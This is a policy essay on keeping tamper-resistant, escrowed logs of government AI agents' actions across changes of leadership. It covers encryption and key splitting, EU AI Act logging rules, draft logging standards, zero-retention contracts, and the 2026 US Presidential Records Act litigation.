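ICANN makes the ceremonies easy for outsiders to check. *Root Zone DNSSEC KSK Ceremonies Guide*, by Schlyter and Lamb (2010), provides for both an internal and an external witness. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 5* (2011) offers the annotated script, computer logs and video from three cameras for download from the ceremony of 11 May 2011. The agency could do the same when a successor asks to open the March entries. ICANN's arrangement offers weaker protection against a hostile owner, because one organization manages the key and both sites are in the same country.

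### Encryption that has to last for decades

An attacker who can break the encryption does not need the key holders. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) reported that researchers testing unreleased models at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods meant to withstand quantum computers. The companies will not publish their methods, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026).

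US agencies said the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat, but *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) also reports that the National Security Agency warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. Someone who copies the log from one of its several custodians in 2026 can wait until 2040 to try to decrypt it. Neither refreshing the key shares nor switching later to better encryption will protect the stolen copy. The agency should therefore encrypt the log with a post-quantum standard from the first entry.

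Days before the joint statement, Anthropic published a new theoretical method for attacking two of those standards with a quantum computer. Martin (2026), in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, notes that the attack would need more operations than there are atoms in the universe. A cautious agency could encrypt each entry twice, once with an established method and once with a post-quantum one, so that an attacker would have to break both.

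Shamir's shares are immune to such discoveries because their secrecy does not depend on a calculation being hard. Feldman's test and the R⁷ method depend on a hard calculation that a large quantum computer could solve. Threshold decryption under the new standards needs more complicated methods. Until those are mature, the agency may have to split a post-quantum private key with Shamir's scheme and let the holders rebuild it briefly on an offline computer, with witnesses present.

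### Time locks

A time lock replaces the holders with a calculation that takes a known amount of time. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed one in 1996. The person who locks the key multiplies two secret prime numbers to get a large number N. Anyone who wants to open the lock has to square a given number, divide by N, keep the remainder, and repeat the process on the remainder a set number of times. The final number unlocks the key. Extra computers barely help, because each squaring needs the result of the one before. The person who made the lock can use the two primes to take a shortcut. At ten million squarings a second, a one-year lock needs about 315 trillion squarings.

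A time-lock puzzle has no key holders who could refuse, die or lose a share, but the time needed to solve it can only be estimated. In 1999 Rivest published a puzzle that he expected to take about 35 years. Bernard Fabrot, a Belgian programmer, solved it in 2019 after roughly three and a half years of computing. The lock also fails if someone can factor N, the product of two secret primes, which a large quantum computer could do.

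A more basic problem for the agency is that a time lock opens the record to everyone. It can't release the order behind the refusals while withholding the 40 names, and nobody can postpone the release if a vengeful government is in power on the opening date. A network of servers that publishes keys on fixed dates makes the release time more exact, but the record again depends on holders, since enough dishonest operators working together could release the keys early.

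Time locks seem more useful as a supplement. The agency could create a sixth share and publish it under a ten-year lock. Once that share opened, any two of the five holders could use it to decrypt the log. On the assumptions above, this would cut the chance that the log stays locked from 0.16 to 0.03, but raise the chance that captured holders could read it to 0.26. The names may be less dangerous after ten years, however. Someone would have to make a new time-locked share each time the holders refreshed theirs.

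### The objections to key escrow

Security experts have for decades opposed one form of key deposit, in which encryption products leave the police a way to obtain the keys. The US government sought this in the 1990s, and its best-known proposal was the Clipper chip, an encryption device with a master key held in escrow. *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997) argued that any system with such access would be less secure and more expensive than one without it. When police forces renewed the demand, most of the same group concluded in *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) that the damage would now be even greater.

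Much of their case concerns features that the licensing agency doesn't need. The police wanted secret access to everyone's communications, at any hour and within two hours of a request. In 1997 the United States alone had more than 17,000 law enforcement agencies that might request access, and a key holder would have had to tell genuine requests from false ones quickly. The 2015 paper adds the problem of deciding which countries' governments should have access. It also points out that this speed would rule out keeping keys offline or splitting them among several holders, as security engineers would normally do with very valuable keys. The licensing agency's key holders can take a week to consider a request and can announce it publicly.

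Both papers treat an organization's own stored data differently. The 1997 paper lists secret sharing as one way a business can make sure it can still read its files. The 2015 paper observes that many companies already deposit the keys to employees' laptops, and that this works tolerably well. In its example, an investigator who wants to read a rogue trader's laptop has the police serve a decryption notice on the bank's chief executive. That would fail at the licensing agency because its head is the suspect, so the agency needs key holders outside the agency even though the data is its own.

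Several of the objections still apply:

- Insiders can abuse their access. Between 1996 and 2006, insiders at Telecom Italia appear to have enabled the wiretapping of 6,000 people, including judges and politicians. A threshold makes such abuse harder, but three corrupt holders out of five can still do it.
- A stored key is a target for as long as it exists. The agency can't erase each decryption key right after use, as many communication systems do, because a successor has to be able to read March's entries in June. Monthly keys at least limit each theft to one month.
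- Key holders change over the years. One may relax its security, go bankrupt or be bought by a competitor.
- Extra machinery brings extra flaws. Researchers found several in the Clipper system after its introduction, although the National Security Agency had designed it.

It is also hard to call the log the agency's own data, since much of it describes applicants who never agreed to the arrangement. Europe is still debating whether to scan private messages. By 1 December 2026, 594 scientists had signed *Concerns of scientists and researchers Regarding the Proposed Detection Measures* (2026), a letter opposing such scanning. A law requiring agencies to deposit keys to their agents' logs would need narrow wording, so that nobody could later extend it to citizens' messages.

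The 1997 paper also warns against depositing signing keys. An organization that loses a decryption key loses its data, but one that loses a signing key can cancel it and issue a new one. If the five holders also had shares of the key that signs the agency's log, any three of them could sign a forged instruction in the agency's name.

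## Rules that require AI systems to keep logs

Witnesses, custodians and key holders limit what the head of an agency can hide, so a head with something to hide won't set them up unless the law requires it. The broadest relevant law is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which will require some AI systems to keep logs from December 2027 at the earliest. It leaves those logs with the organization that supplies or runs the system.

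### What the EU AI Act requires

The logging duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. These are AI systems for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, welfare benefits and policing, and AI in products covered by the safety laws in its Annex I, such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for" the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks and major modifications, tracking the product after its sale, and monitoring its operation.

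These purposes do not include finding out who gave an unlawful order. Article 12 lists specific fields only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. Those systems will have to log when each use began and ended, which database they searched, which input led to a match and who verified the result. A benefits office, by contrast, need not log who told its agent to refuse a claim.

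Article 19, as it appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the provider, which develops the system or puts its own name on it, to keep the logs. Paragraph 6 of the European Commission's *Article 26* requires the same of the deployer, which uses the system. Both must keep the logs for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise.

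Each duty covers only the logs that the provider or deployer itself controls. If the licensing agency ran a high-risk agent on its own servers, it would have to keep the logs, and the supplier might have none. If the agency had built the agent itself, it would be both provider and deployer, and its head would control compliance with both duties.

None of the three articles requires tamper evidence, a copy outside the organization or a second writer. Article 15 does require high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance, but this doesn't cover the head of the agency, who is an authorised insider.

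The Act has stricter rules for keeping technical documentation than for keeping logs. A provider must keep a system's documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service, so a successor may be able to read how an agent worked long after the log of its actions is gone. Member states must also set conditions for keeping the documentation available if the provider goes bankrupt. Article 19 has no such provision for logs, although bankruptcy is one of the most common ways for a company's records to change hands.

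National authorities can demand a provider's logs if they give reasons. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act to give the AI Office, part of the European Commission, a stronger power. The Office can now order a company or public body to keep all the data and documents the Office considers necessary for checking compliance. It can also inspect premises, copy records and seal them.

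Such an order would be more useful at a handover than the six-month minimum, because it comes from outside the national government. But the AI Office can use it only for the systems that Article 75 puts under its supervision, and it has to suspect something before the logs expire. It must also inform the national supervisory authority before it inspects, which could give a guilty government time to prepare. The Office has five years to penalize an infringement, but the logs that might prove it only have to be kept for six months.

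### Start dates and exemptions

The duties for Annex III uses were due to start in August 2026. The amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027, and those for Annex I products to 2 August 2028, because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late.

The Act will not apply to a high-risk system already in use on the relevant date unless its design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply regardless, but they have until 2 August 2030. The head of such an authority who took office in June 2026 for a four-year term could therefore spend the whole term using an older agent not yet subject to the logging duties.

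The duties may not apply to the licensing agency at all, because Annex III covers welfare benefits and other essential public services but not licences in general. The amending regulation has a recital on bias in AI systems outside the high-risk group, and its example is tools that assess applications for public permits and licences. Recitals explain the law without adding to it. According to this one, bias in such tools can restrict people's rights. The logging duties would still apply to them only if they also fit one of the high-risk categories.

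The Act also exempts AI supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whoever runs it. This includes a general-purpose model that a ministry uses only for national security. The European Commission describes the exemption more narrowly, as covering systems "exclusively designed" for those purposes.

Because of the word "exclusively", the agency's head couldn't exempt agents that also handle ordinary licences by calling the 40 refusals a security matter. But the head could send the 40 files to a separate agent that does only "security screening". A contributor to Verfassungsblog, a forum on constitutional law, argues that national security is hard to distinguish from public security, which the Act does cover. A court might therefore reject the label, but probably not within six months.

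### Six months of logs and a four-year term

At 1,000 actions a day, the agency's agents would write about 1.46 million log entries in a four-year term. If the agency kept each entry only as long as the law requires, a successor would find about 180,000 of them.

*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) compares the AI Act's minimum with those in other rules. The table adds the SEC's rule for brokers and a California regulation. Since October 2025, that regulation has required employers, including public ones, to keep data from automated systems that help make employment decisions.

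| Rule | Minimum period | Share of a four-year term covered on its last day |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, logs of high-risk systems | 6 months | One-eighth |
| PCI DSS, the payment-card industry's security standard | 12 months, the last 3 immediately accessible | One-quarter |
| US federal memorandum M-21-31, security logs | 12 months, then 18 months in cold storage | Five-eighths |
| California, automated employment decisions | 4 years | All |
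| SEC, brokers' daily records of trades | 6 years | All |

Only the EU and California rules in this table were written with automated decisions in mind. Another California law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of the most powerful models. It requires a developer that redacts its published safety documents to keep the unredacted text for five years. That text could help someone investigating the developer, but the law does not require logs of what customers' agents do.

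Six months may be enough to investigate a malfunction, which seems to be the main purpose of Article 12, but it is too short for misconduct that only a new leader would want to investigate. The phrase "appropriate to the intended purpose" allows a longer period, and the Commission has to publish guidelines on how Articles 12 and 26 apply. It could state there that logs of a public authority's instructions, approvals and adverse decisions need to be kept beyond the term of the official responsible. National parliaments could also write that into law without waiting for the Commission.

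### Draft standards for agent logs

Engineers are drafting the details that the Act leaves out. None of the documents below had legal force in December 2026.

| Document | Status | Tamper evidence | Outside copy | Second writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24970 | International standard, final draft | Unclear from free summaries | Backups, but possibly the owner's own | Unclear from free summaries |
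| prEN 18229-1 | European standard, draft | Unclear from free summaries | Unclear from free summaries | Unclear from free summaries |
| AI Identity Management System (AIMS) | Internet working-group draft | Required | None that Zhao mentions | Not required |
| *Agent Audit Trail* | Individual proposal | Hash chain required, signatures optional | Not part of the format | Not part of the format |
| *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* | Individual proposal | Signatures recommended | Optional link to an outside register | Not part of the format |
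| NIST AI 300-1 and AI 200-2 | US public drafts | Not logging standards | Not logging standards | Not logging standards |

The first two matter most for the AI Act. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international committee supplies the technical specification and the European one maps it to the Act. A company that follows the finished European standard will be presumed to comply with the Act. The European standards bodies' catalogue entry, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (CEN-CENELEC, 2025), gives June 2027 as the publication date for the European edition of the international standard. That would leave less than six months before the first duties apply.

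Outsiders have trouble judging either draft. Zhao, whose review of claims about agents covers the current standards, could not read the drafts. VDE, the German electrical engineers' association, calls in its summary of AI system logging for secure backups of logs that an organization is legally required to keep. The summary leaves the choice of who may read, write or delete logs to "governance schemes". At the licensing agency, the head under suspicion would approve that scheme.

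#### The internet drafts

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, publishes drafts at two levels. Anyone can submit an individual draft, which lapses after six months unless its author renews it. A working-group draft has a committee's backing but is still unfinished.

AIMS, the working-group draft on how agents prove their identity and obtain permissions, requires tamper-evident audit records. Under the draft, an approval issued by a separate authorization server counts as authorization, but a click on "confirm" in an agent's own interface does not. This would help the successor, because the agency could not pass off such a click as an officer's approval. However, Zhao points out that the seven fields AIMS requires include the requested action but not the arguments that determine its effect. The agency's log could show that an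 agent changed an application's status without showing which application or what the new status was.

Sharif's *Agent Audit Trail*, an individual draft whose first version expired on 29 September 2026, requires logs to store a hash of those arguments instead of the arguments themselves. The format adds no random data before hashing. A successor could therefore recover by guessing a short command, such as an application number with "refused", but so could any outsider with the log. The list of 40 names is far too long to guess, so the successor would need a copy from elsewhere.

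The format also starts a new hash chain for each agent session. If someone deletes the whole session in which the agents refused the 40 applicants, every remaining chain still passes verification. To detect the deletion, the agency would need to link the sessions or publish checkpoints that cover them all.

The draft by Birkholz and colleagues is also an individual one, and its first version expired on 29 August 2026. It describes much fuller records, which can contain the prompts, replies, tool inputs and results, and the model's reasoning where it is available. The draft recommends signatures, write-once storage and at least 12 months' retention, and the signed records can go into outside registers similar to the logs for website certificates. Its first goal is to assure readers that a recorded conversation is the one that took place. A signature alone can't assure them of this if the harness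 writes the record, as the experiments with falsified logs showed.

Both individual drafts also contain errors about the AI Act. Sharif writes that Article 12 requires logs to conform to recognized standards, but it does not. Birkholz and colleagues cite Article 19 for the authorities' access to logs, which is in Article 21. An agency that adopts either format should check the draft's legal claims against the Act.

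#### NIST and other guidance

The current drafts from NIST, the US standards institute, cover related subjects. AI 300-1 offers templates for documenting datasets and models but leaves whole systems to future work, so it has no field for the approval steps around an agent. AI 200-2 covers evaluation. Zhao asks standard setters to require a named second writer for every class of consequential action, whose account is regularly compared with the agent's log.

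ETSI TS 104 223, a specification published by a European telecommunications standards body in April 2025, would come closer to recording the order behind the refusals. It calls for an audit log of changes to system prompts, the standing instructions an agent receives. If the head had the March instruction added to the agents' system prompt, the log would show when the prompt changed. An instruction given in an ordinary request would fall under the specification's broader call to log user actions.

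Auditability is at least widely accepted as a principle. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) include it among ten principles for managing the risks of agents, in a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They add that the practices behind these principles vary considerably in maturity.

### Contracts that forbid the provider to keep anything

Government contracts with AI companies often require zero data retention, according to Forethought. This means the provider keeps neither the prompt nor the reply after responding. Forethought gives this as one reason AI companies are badly placed to police what governments do with their models.

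There are good reasons for such contracts. Prompts may contain tax files, medical histories, the names of police informers or military plans. A provider that stored prompts for many agencies would hold a collection that no single agency has, and a single break-in or dishonest employee could expose it. The provider could also gain leverage over the government by knowing what officials ask.

Courts can also order companies to keep logs during lawsuits. In May 2025 a US court hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI said the order did not affect business customers with zero-retention agreements. That would reassure a government with such an agreement, but it might not reassure the next government, because a court can't make a company produce records it never stored.

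Article 19 of the AI Act requires providers to keep only the logs under their control, so a provider that stores no logs has nothing to keep. The agency's own log may then be the only full record of the exchanges between its agents and the model. An outgoing agency head could also renegotiate the contract late in the term so that the provider stores no logs, and cite privacy as the reason.

Even with zero retention by the provider, custodians outside the agency could keep encrypted copies of model traffic, sent by the relay that records it. If the contract explicitly allowed it, the provider could also keep the time of each call and a hash of the call combined with random data from the agency. This would help expose a prompt that a later agency head forged.

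Even under a strict zero-retention contract, the provider probably keeps billing records. If it charged for 200 more calls in March than the agency's log contains, the successor would know that entries were missing, but not what they contained. A sensible rule would let an agency buy zero retention only after naming another party to hold the encrypted record.

### Agent logs as public records

If the law treats a log as a public record, citizens may be able to request it and officials may need permission to destroy it. In an early test in Britain, the magazine *New Scientist* reported in March 2025 that it had used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain ChatGPT conversations of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. Kyle's department released prompts and answers from his official work, including questions about why small British businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he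 should appear on.

The release treated both the minister's questions and the chatbot's answers as official information. It was one department's decision, not a court ruling, so other authorities don't have to follow it. An agent's log is a harder case, since it may contain thousands of tool calls that no official saw. But the British Act covers recorded information in any form, including information that someone else holds on an authority's behalf. That should include an escrowed copy of the log, unless an exemption applies, such as those for national security and personal data.

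The Act gives access to existing information but does not require an agency to create a log. It is an offence under the Act to destroy information to prevent its disclosure, but only after someone has requested it. For example, if a journalist asked on 1 May for the instructions that the licensing agents received in March, with applicants' names removed, anyone who deleted them on 31 May to keep them from the journalist could be prosecuted. Forethought suggests making systematic requests for government AI usage logs in the United States, where the duty to preserve them depends on federal and presidential records statutes.

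A guilty agency's lawyers would probably dispute the definition of a record, as South Africa's state lawyers did. They could argue that the agency's AI agent logs are program-generated technical data, and that only the final decision letters are records. Legislators could prevent that argument by naming agent logs, prompts and approvals in the definition.

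## The dispute over United States presidential and federal records in 2026

A clear legal definition of a record helps only while the government accepts the law that contains it. On 1 April 2026, lawyers at the US Justice Department concluded that the entire Presidential Records Act, which makes White House records public property, is unconstitutional. The Act requires no outside witness, copy or key holder while a president is in office, so the dispute tests how well the law alone protects records.

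### From Nixon's tapes to the Presidential Records Act

For nearly two centuries, American presidents treated their official papers as private property and took them home when they left office. Congress sometimes bought the papers. The custom broke down after Richard Nixon resigned on 9 August 1974 because of the Watergate scandal. According to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of the Presidential Records Act* (2026), Nixon wanted some 42 million pages and 880 tape recordings sent to his home in California. He then made an agreement with the Administrator of General Services, who managed government property. The administrator would destroy any tapes Nixon chose, and all remaining tapes when he died or on 1 September 1984, whichever came first.

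Congress cancelled the agreement that year with a law that gave the government possession of the tapes and papers. Nixon sued and lost in the Supreme Court in 1977, in *Nixon v. Administrator of General Services*. The Court gave weight to the materials staying inside the executive branch, where career archivists would screen them. It also reasoned that a sitting president should not have to depend on the "whim" of a predecessor to find out what the government had decided.

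An appeals court later held that the papers had belonged to Nixon when Congress took them, so the government owed compensation. The government agreed in 2000 to pay $18 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping* (2026). The Presidential Records Act of 1978 avoided this problem by applying only to future presidents. Under the Act, the United States owns each official record from the start, so a president never acquires any right to it.

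### Who keeps the records and who can destroy them

An older law, the Federal Records Act of 1950, covers federal agencies. If the licensing agency were one of them, that law would govern its agents' logs, provided they counted as records. The Presidential Records Act would govern the logs of an agent that worked for the president's staff.

| | Presidential Records Act | Federal Records Act |
|---|---|---|
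| Whose records | The president, the vice president, and their staff and advisers | Federal agencies |
| Custody during a term | The president alone | The agency |
| Who decides on disposal | The president, after hearing from the Archivist | The Archivist, who has to approve the agency's plans |
| Custody after a term | The Archivist, as soon as the president leaves office | The agency, until it transfers permanent records to the National Archives |
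| Public requests | After five years, or up to twelve for some categories | At any time, with exemptions |
| Response to unlawful destruction | None specified | The agency head or the Archivist asks the attorney general to act |

The Archivist, who heads the National Archives, can refuse an agency permission to destroy records but can only delay a president. Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia describes the procedure for presidents in *American Historical Association v. Trump* (2026), the main ruling in the dispute so far. A president may dispose of records that no longer have administrative, historical, informational or evidentiary value, but must first get the Archivist's views in writing. If the Archivist thinks Congress may be interested, he or she must notify Congress, and the president must wait at least 60 days. The president can then destroy the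 records unless Congress has passed a law to prevent it. Courts can't review the president's judgement that the records have no value.

The Presidential Records Act has no enforcement mechanism, according to CBS News' *Justice Department says law requiring president to turn over records*. Employees who deliberately break its rule on unofficial messaging accounts can face discipline, but their supervisor decides whether they broke it.

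Anyone who destroys records can still face charges under general criminal law. Wilfully and unlawfully destroying a record filed in a public office carries up to three years in prison. An official who had custody of the record also loses their office and can't hold another federal one. The maximum rises to 20 years for someone who corruptly destroys a document to keep it out of an official proceeding. That includes a proceeding before Congress, even one that has not yet begun.

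These penalties are severe, but prosecutors have to prove intent, and federal prosecutors work for the same Justice Department that has now told the president the Act is void. An official who deleted messages relying on that advice would have a good defence. A new administration could bring charges, usually within five years of the offence, but the outgoing president can issue pardons first.

### The case against the Act

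The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) advises the president and federal agencies on the law. By custom, its opinions bind the executive branch, but not Congress or the courts. It wrote the April opinion at the request of the White House counsel.

OLC starts from the principle that Congress has only the powers the Constitution gives it. Congress can regulate the agencies it creates, but the Constitution created the presidency, and Congress can't abolish it. OLC finds nothing in the Constitution that gives Congress the power to take presidential papers.

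History partly supports this view. In 1792 a congressional committee asked George Washington for papers about a military campaign. His cabinet, which included Alexander Hamilton and Thomas Jefferson, agreed that he could withhold papers when the public good required it. He negotiated, the committee narrowed its request, and he provided the papers. Later presidents refused many similar requests, and Congress bargained for papers or bought them instead of legislating. William Howard Taft, a former president, admitted in 1916 that some of the most interesting documents of an administration were lost to the public this way. Congress tolerated those losses until 1974, and OLC infers from this that Congress never had the power to prevent them.

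OLC also argues that the Act lacks a proper purpose. Congress may demand information that will help it legislate, but in *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), a case about subpoenas for a president's financial records, the Supreme Court told judges to examine such demands with special care when they target a president. The 1978 Act covers the official records of every future president, whether or not Congress has any law in mind, and OLC does not accept keeping records for posterity as a sufficient reason. OLC says the 1977 ruling does not settle the question because it dealt with one president's papers in an emergency, and also argues that the ruling was wrong.

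The government's lawyers also raise the practical concerns that advisers may hold back unpopular advice if they expect the public to read it one day, and that keeping records takes up staff time.

OLC's comparison with the judiciary may be its best argument. If Congress can claim the president's working papers, it is hard to see why it couldn't claim those of Supreme Court justices. Bates left that question open, noting only that a court would have to weigh different factors, such as judges' life tenure and the effect of disclosure on fair proceedings.

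### The replies

OLC does not discuss the constitutional clause that seems most relevant, which lets Congress make rules for "Territory or other Property belonging to the United States". Governments ordinarily own the work their employees produce. In court, the administration's lawyers conceded that records elsewhere in the executive branch are federal property, as are the paper and computers in the White House. Bates concluded that Congress could therefore claim future presidents' records too. He also relied on Congress's power to pass laws that help the other branches do their work, since new presidents need to know what their predecessors decided.

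OLC took the opposite view in 1978, when one of its officials told Congress that the bill raised "no substantial separation of powers problems". In Just Security's *The Presidential Records Act is Constitutional*, the lawyer Christopher Fonzone adds that OLC published formal opinions on the Act in 2004, 2007 and 2021 without questioning its validity. No earlier president challenged the Act as a whole, and neither did Donald Trump in his first term.

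The comparison with congressional subpoenas is also weak. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Act gives Congress no right to see a sitting president's records. One provision lets committees ask for a former president's records, but both the former and the current president can object. The Act also states that if a court strikes down one part, the rest remains in force, so the duty to preserve records should survive even if the committee provision were invalid.

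Fonzone also objects that OLC's reading of the 1977 case would let Congress act only in an emergency like Nixon's. Congress would then have to wait for evidence that a president was destroying records, by which time many might be gone. The same objection applies to any rule that protects an agent's log only after someone suspects wrongdoing.

Some critics of the Act would accept a narrower law. Michael Edney, a conservative lawyer who worked in George W. Bush's administration, told NPR that Congress could probably pass a "thoughtful" preservation statute (*Do Americans own the president's papers?*, 2026). He objects to automatic access for Congress and to the presumption that the public will eventually see the records. On preservation alone, the replies to OLC seem much stronger than OLC's case.

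### What the White House told its staff

On 2 April, the day after the opinion, White House counsel David Warrington sent staff new guidance. Much of it resembled the old rules. Staff were not to delete emails permanently or take records with them when they left. But they needed to keep a text message only if it was the "sole record" of a decision or government action, or contained unique information.

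Bates saw that this exception could cover nearly everything, because the guidance encouraged staff to copy any unique information from a text into an email or memo. The text was then no longer unique, so they could delete it. The Act makes no such exception and requires staff who use an unofficial messaging account to copy each official message to a government account, either when they send it or within 20 days.

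A White House technology official told the court that a database still archived texts from work phones. The database did not cover personal phones, which the guidance discouraged but did not ban. The guidance also had no rules for disposing of records or for records that the president or vice president created. At the hearing, the government's lawyers could not promise that the president would notify the Archivist before destroying any records.

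An agency could apply the same exception to its agents by having an agent summarize each day's work, declaring the summary the official record and deleting the log as a duplicate. The licensing agency's summary for 12 March might read "processed 1,000 applications in line with policy" and omit the 40 names. Whoever writes the summary decides what counts as unique, so a law on agent records should forbid agencies from deleting a log on the grounds that a summary exists.

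### The injunction of 20 May

The American Historical Association and the watchdog group American Oversight sued four days after the guidance appeared. The Freedom of the Press Foundation and Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington later brought a second case. On 20 May, Bates issued a preliminary injunction ordering much of the White House to comply with the Act and to stop relying on the opinion and the guidance. He found that the plaintiffs were likely to win but did not finally decide the case.

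The order covers the White House Office, the National Security Council, the vice president's staff and named officials such as the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and her deputy Stephen Miller. American Oversight reports that it restricts the use of text and disappearing-message accounts for official records. Bloomberg Government's *White House Officials Must Comply with Presidential Records Act* (2026) reports that the order does not apply to Trump or Vice President JD Vance.

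Courts generally can't order a president to perform official duties, and Bates did not need to decide whether they can order a vice president to do so. Their aides must still preserve any records the president or vice president sends them, but the order does not cover a note that the president writes and never shows to anyone. The plaintiffs also asked Bates to make officials tell the court if they knew the president was destroying records, but he refused, calling this too intrusive and impossible to administer.

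Bates also left out the National Archives, because the plaintiffs had not shown that it had changed its practice, and the Justice Department, because it has no duties under the Act. He noted that the Archives doesn't appear to have the power to pursue unlawfully removed presidential records.

The order took effect on 26 May, 54 days after the guidance. That is quick for a court, but the licensing agency's agents would have written 54,000 log entries in that time. Bates acted before the final judgment partly because deleted messages could not be recovered later, which the government did not dispute. His order could protect only the messages that still existed when it took effect.

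The same limit had already appeared in a case about federal records. In March 2025, senior officials discussed air strikes on Yemen in a group chat on Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically. American Oversight sued under the Federal Records Act. In June 2025, Judge James Boasberg ordered officials to take steps to save Signal messages that were still at risk, but he concluded that American Oversight had not shown how the court could remedy the loss of messages already deleted.

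#### Why this case reached a judge

Plaintiffs in a federal court have to show that the defendant's conduct harms them or is likely to. These groups regularly request presidential records, but the public can't request records from the current term for about eight years. The government argued that this wait made the harm remote. Bates replied that people will be able to read the records then only if they are preserved now. Edney told NPR he had some doubts about whether the groups were entitled to sue.

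The government also made itself easier to sue by rejecting the Act openly. Earlier rulings by the federal appeals court in Washington prevent judges from reviewing how a president manages records that everyone agrees the Act covers. Bates could intervene because the administration argued that the Act had no force. A president who claimed to follow the Act while aides quietly deleted messages would have been harder to challenge, and the plaintiffs might never have learned of the deletions.

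The head of the licensing agency would have the same reason to keep quiet. An applicant who was refused could probably sue over it, but would first have to suspect that the log held something useful. A public notice whenever an agency shortens a retention period would give outsiders a specific decision to challenge in court.

### The appeal

Bates refused to suspend his order while the government appealed. According to American Oversight's *Watchdogs, Historians Urge Appeals Court to Uphold Order Blocking Trump's Evasion* (2026), the administration's only argument on appeal is that the whole Act is unconstitutional. The plaintiffs answered that the administration must therefore show that the Act is invalid in every application, or that its valid parts can't stand alone. American Oversight's *Lawmakers, National Security Veterans, and Former U.S. Archivists Urge Appeals Court* (2026) reports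 that members of these three groups filed briefs supporting the plaintiffs.

Three judges of the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit heard the case on 16 October. Raw Story's *Judge rips Trump DOJ lawyer to his face over ‘sad’ push* (2026), which relays a *New York Times* report, describes the judges as deeply doubtful. They pointed out that if the papers were private property, a president could sell them or leave them to relatives. Judge Cornelia Pillard suggested that an heir might sell them to a foreign adversary.

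John Bailey, arguing for the Justice Department, warned that a future president might use the records to embarrass a predecessor's staff. He argued that a former president would take better care of the records than a possibly hostile successor would. Pillard called this "such a sad and such a partisan view".

The danger Bailey described is real, as the Stasi's use of Nazi files showed, but his remedy leaves the records with the person they are most likely to incriminate. The Act already offers some protection against a vengeful successor. A departing president can restrict access to sensitive categories of records for up to twelve years, and can go to court if the next president refuses to uphold a claim of privilege. But a new president can see restricted records immediately for official business, a phrase broad enough to be abused.

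Judge Justin Walker, a Trump appointee, raised concerns about the law, asking whether Congress could demand similar disclosure from the Supreme Court and whether a foreign adversary could use AI to mine the stored records. The second concern matters even more for agent logs, which software can already search. It is a good reason to encrypt the logs and split the key, but not to let the outgoing leader keep the only copy.

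The panel does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. Edney thinks the administration wants the Supreme Court to decide the question while its own lawyers can still argue the case. If the Supreme Court agreed with OLC, later presidents would also have no duty to preserve their records, unless Congress found a valid way to restore it.

### Allegations at the Interior Department

Another dispute involved the Federal Records Act. Between August and November 2026, the Interior Department, which manages federal land, faced allegations of shredding documents and using disappearing messages. The department denied the allegations, which remain unproven. The two practices raise different legal questions.

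Shredding is lawful when the Archivist has approved the disposal of that type of record and its retention period is over. To judge the allegation, an investigator would need to know what was in the shredded papers, which disposal schedule covered them, and whether anyone had requested them or a court had ordered the department to keep them. A photograph of a full shredding bin would not establish any of these facts. If the department kept a list of what it destroyed and the rule that allowed each disposal, an honest official could use it to answer a false accusation.

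The Federal Records Act has a similar 20-day copying rule, so disappearing messages are harder to defend if they concerned official business. Deletion also makes it harder to prove what the messages were about, and investigators would have to look for copies on the recipients' phones or in the official accounts.

The allegations came shortly before a new Congress, which convenes in January 2027, and lawmakers have sent letters demanding that officials preserve records for it. Such letters are routine before a change of power in the United States, so they are weak evidence that anyone has destroyed records. Democrats sent them in 2018, before they took control of the House of Representatives, and again in 2020, before Joe Biden replaced Trump. Republicans did so in 2022, before they took the House back.

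A letter lacks the force of a subpoena, which its senders often can't issue until their party takes control. Its main legal value is as notice. An official who deletes files after receiving it will find it hard to deny knowing that Congress wanted them, which helps a prosecutor prove intent. The letter may also encourage a careful employee to save copies of the files. It can do little against someone willing to take the risk, and may even show that person which files to destroy first.

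Preservation letters to an agency that uses AI agents should name logs, prompts, approvals and model versions as well as emails. The letters should also go to the cloud provider, the model provider and the escrow holder, who may be able to suspend automatic deletion without waiting for the agency. If a provider deletes prompts after 30 days, prompts from early November will be gone before the Congress elected that month first meets in January.

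### Rules worth copying for agent logs

Several of the rules in the two Acts would work well for agents. The most basic is to settle ownership in advance, so a law or contract should give the public body ownership of its agents' logs, including those on a supplier's servers, before the agents start work. Otherwise the successor may have to buy the logs, as the government had to pay for Nixon's papers.

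The waiting period before disposal would also help, especially if storage software enforced it. A president who ignores the Presidential Records Act's 60-day waiting period can still burn the papers. But if custodians outside the licensing agency held locked copies, an order to delete the March entries would fail until the custodians had published a notice and the waiting period had ended.

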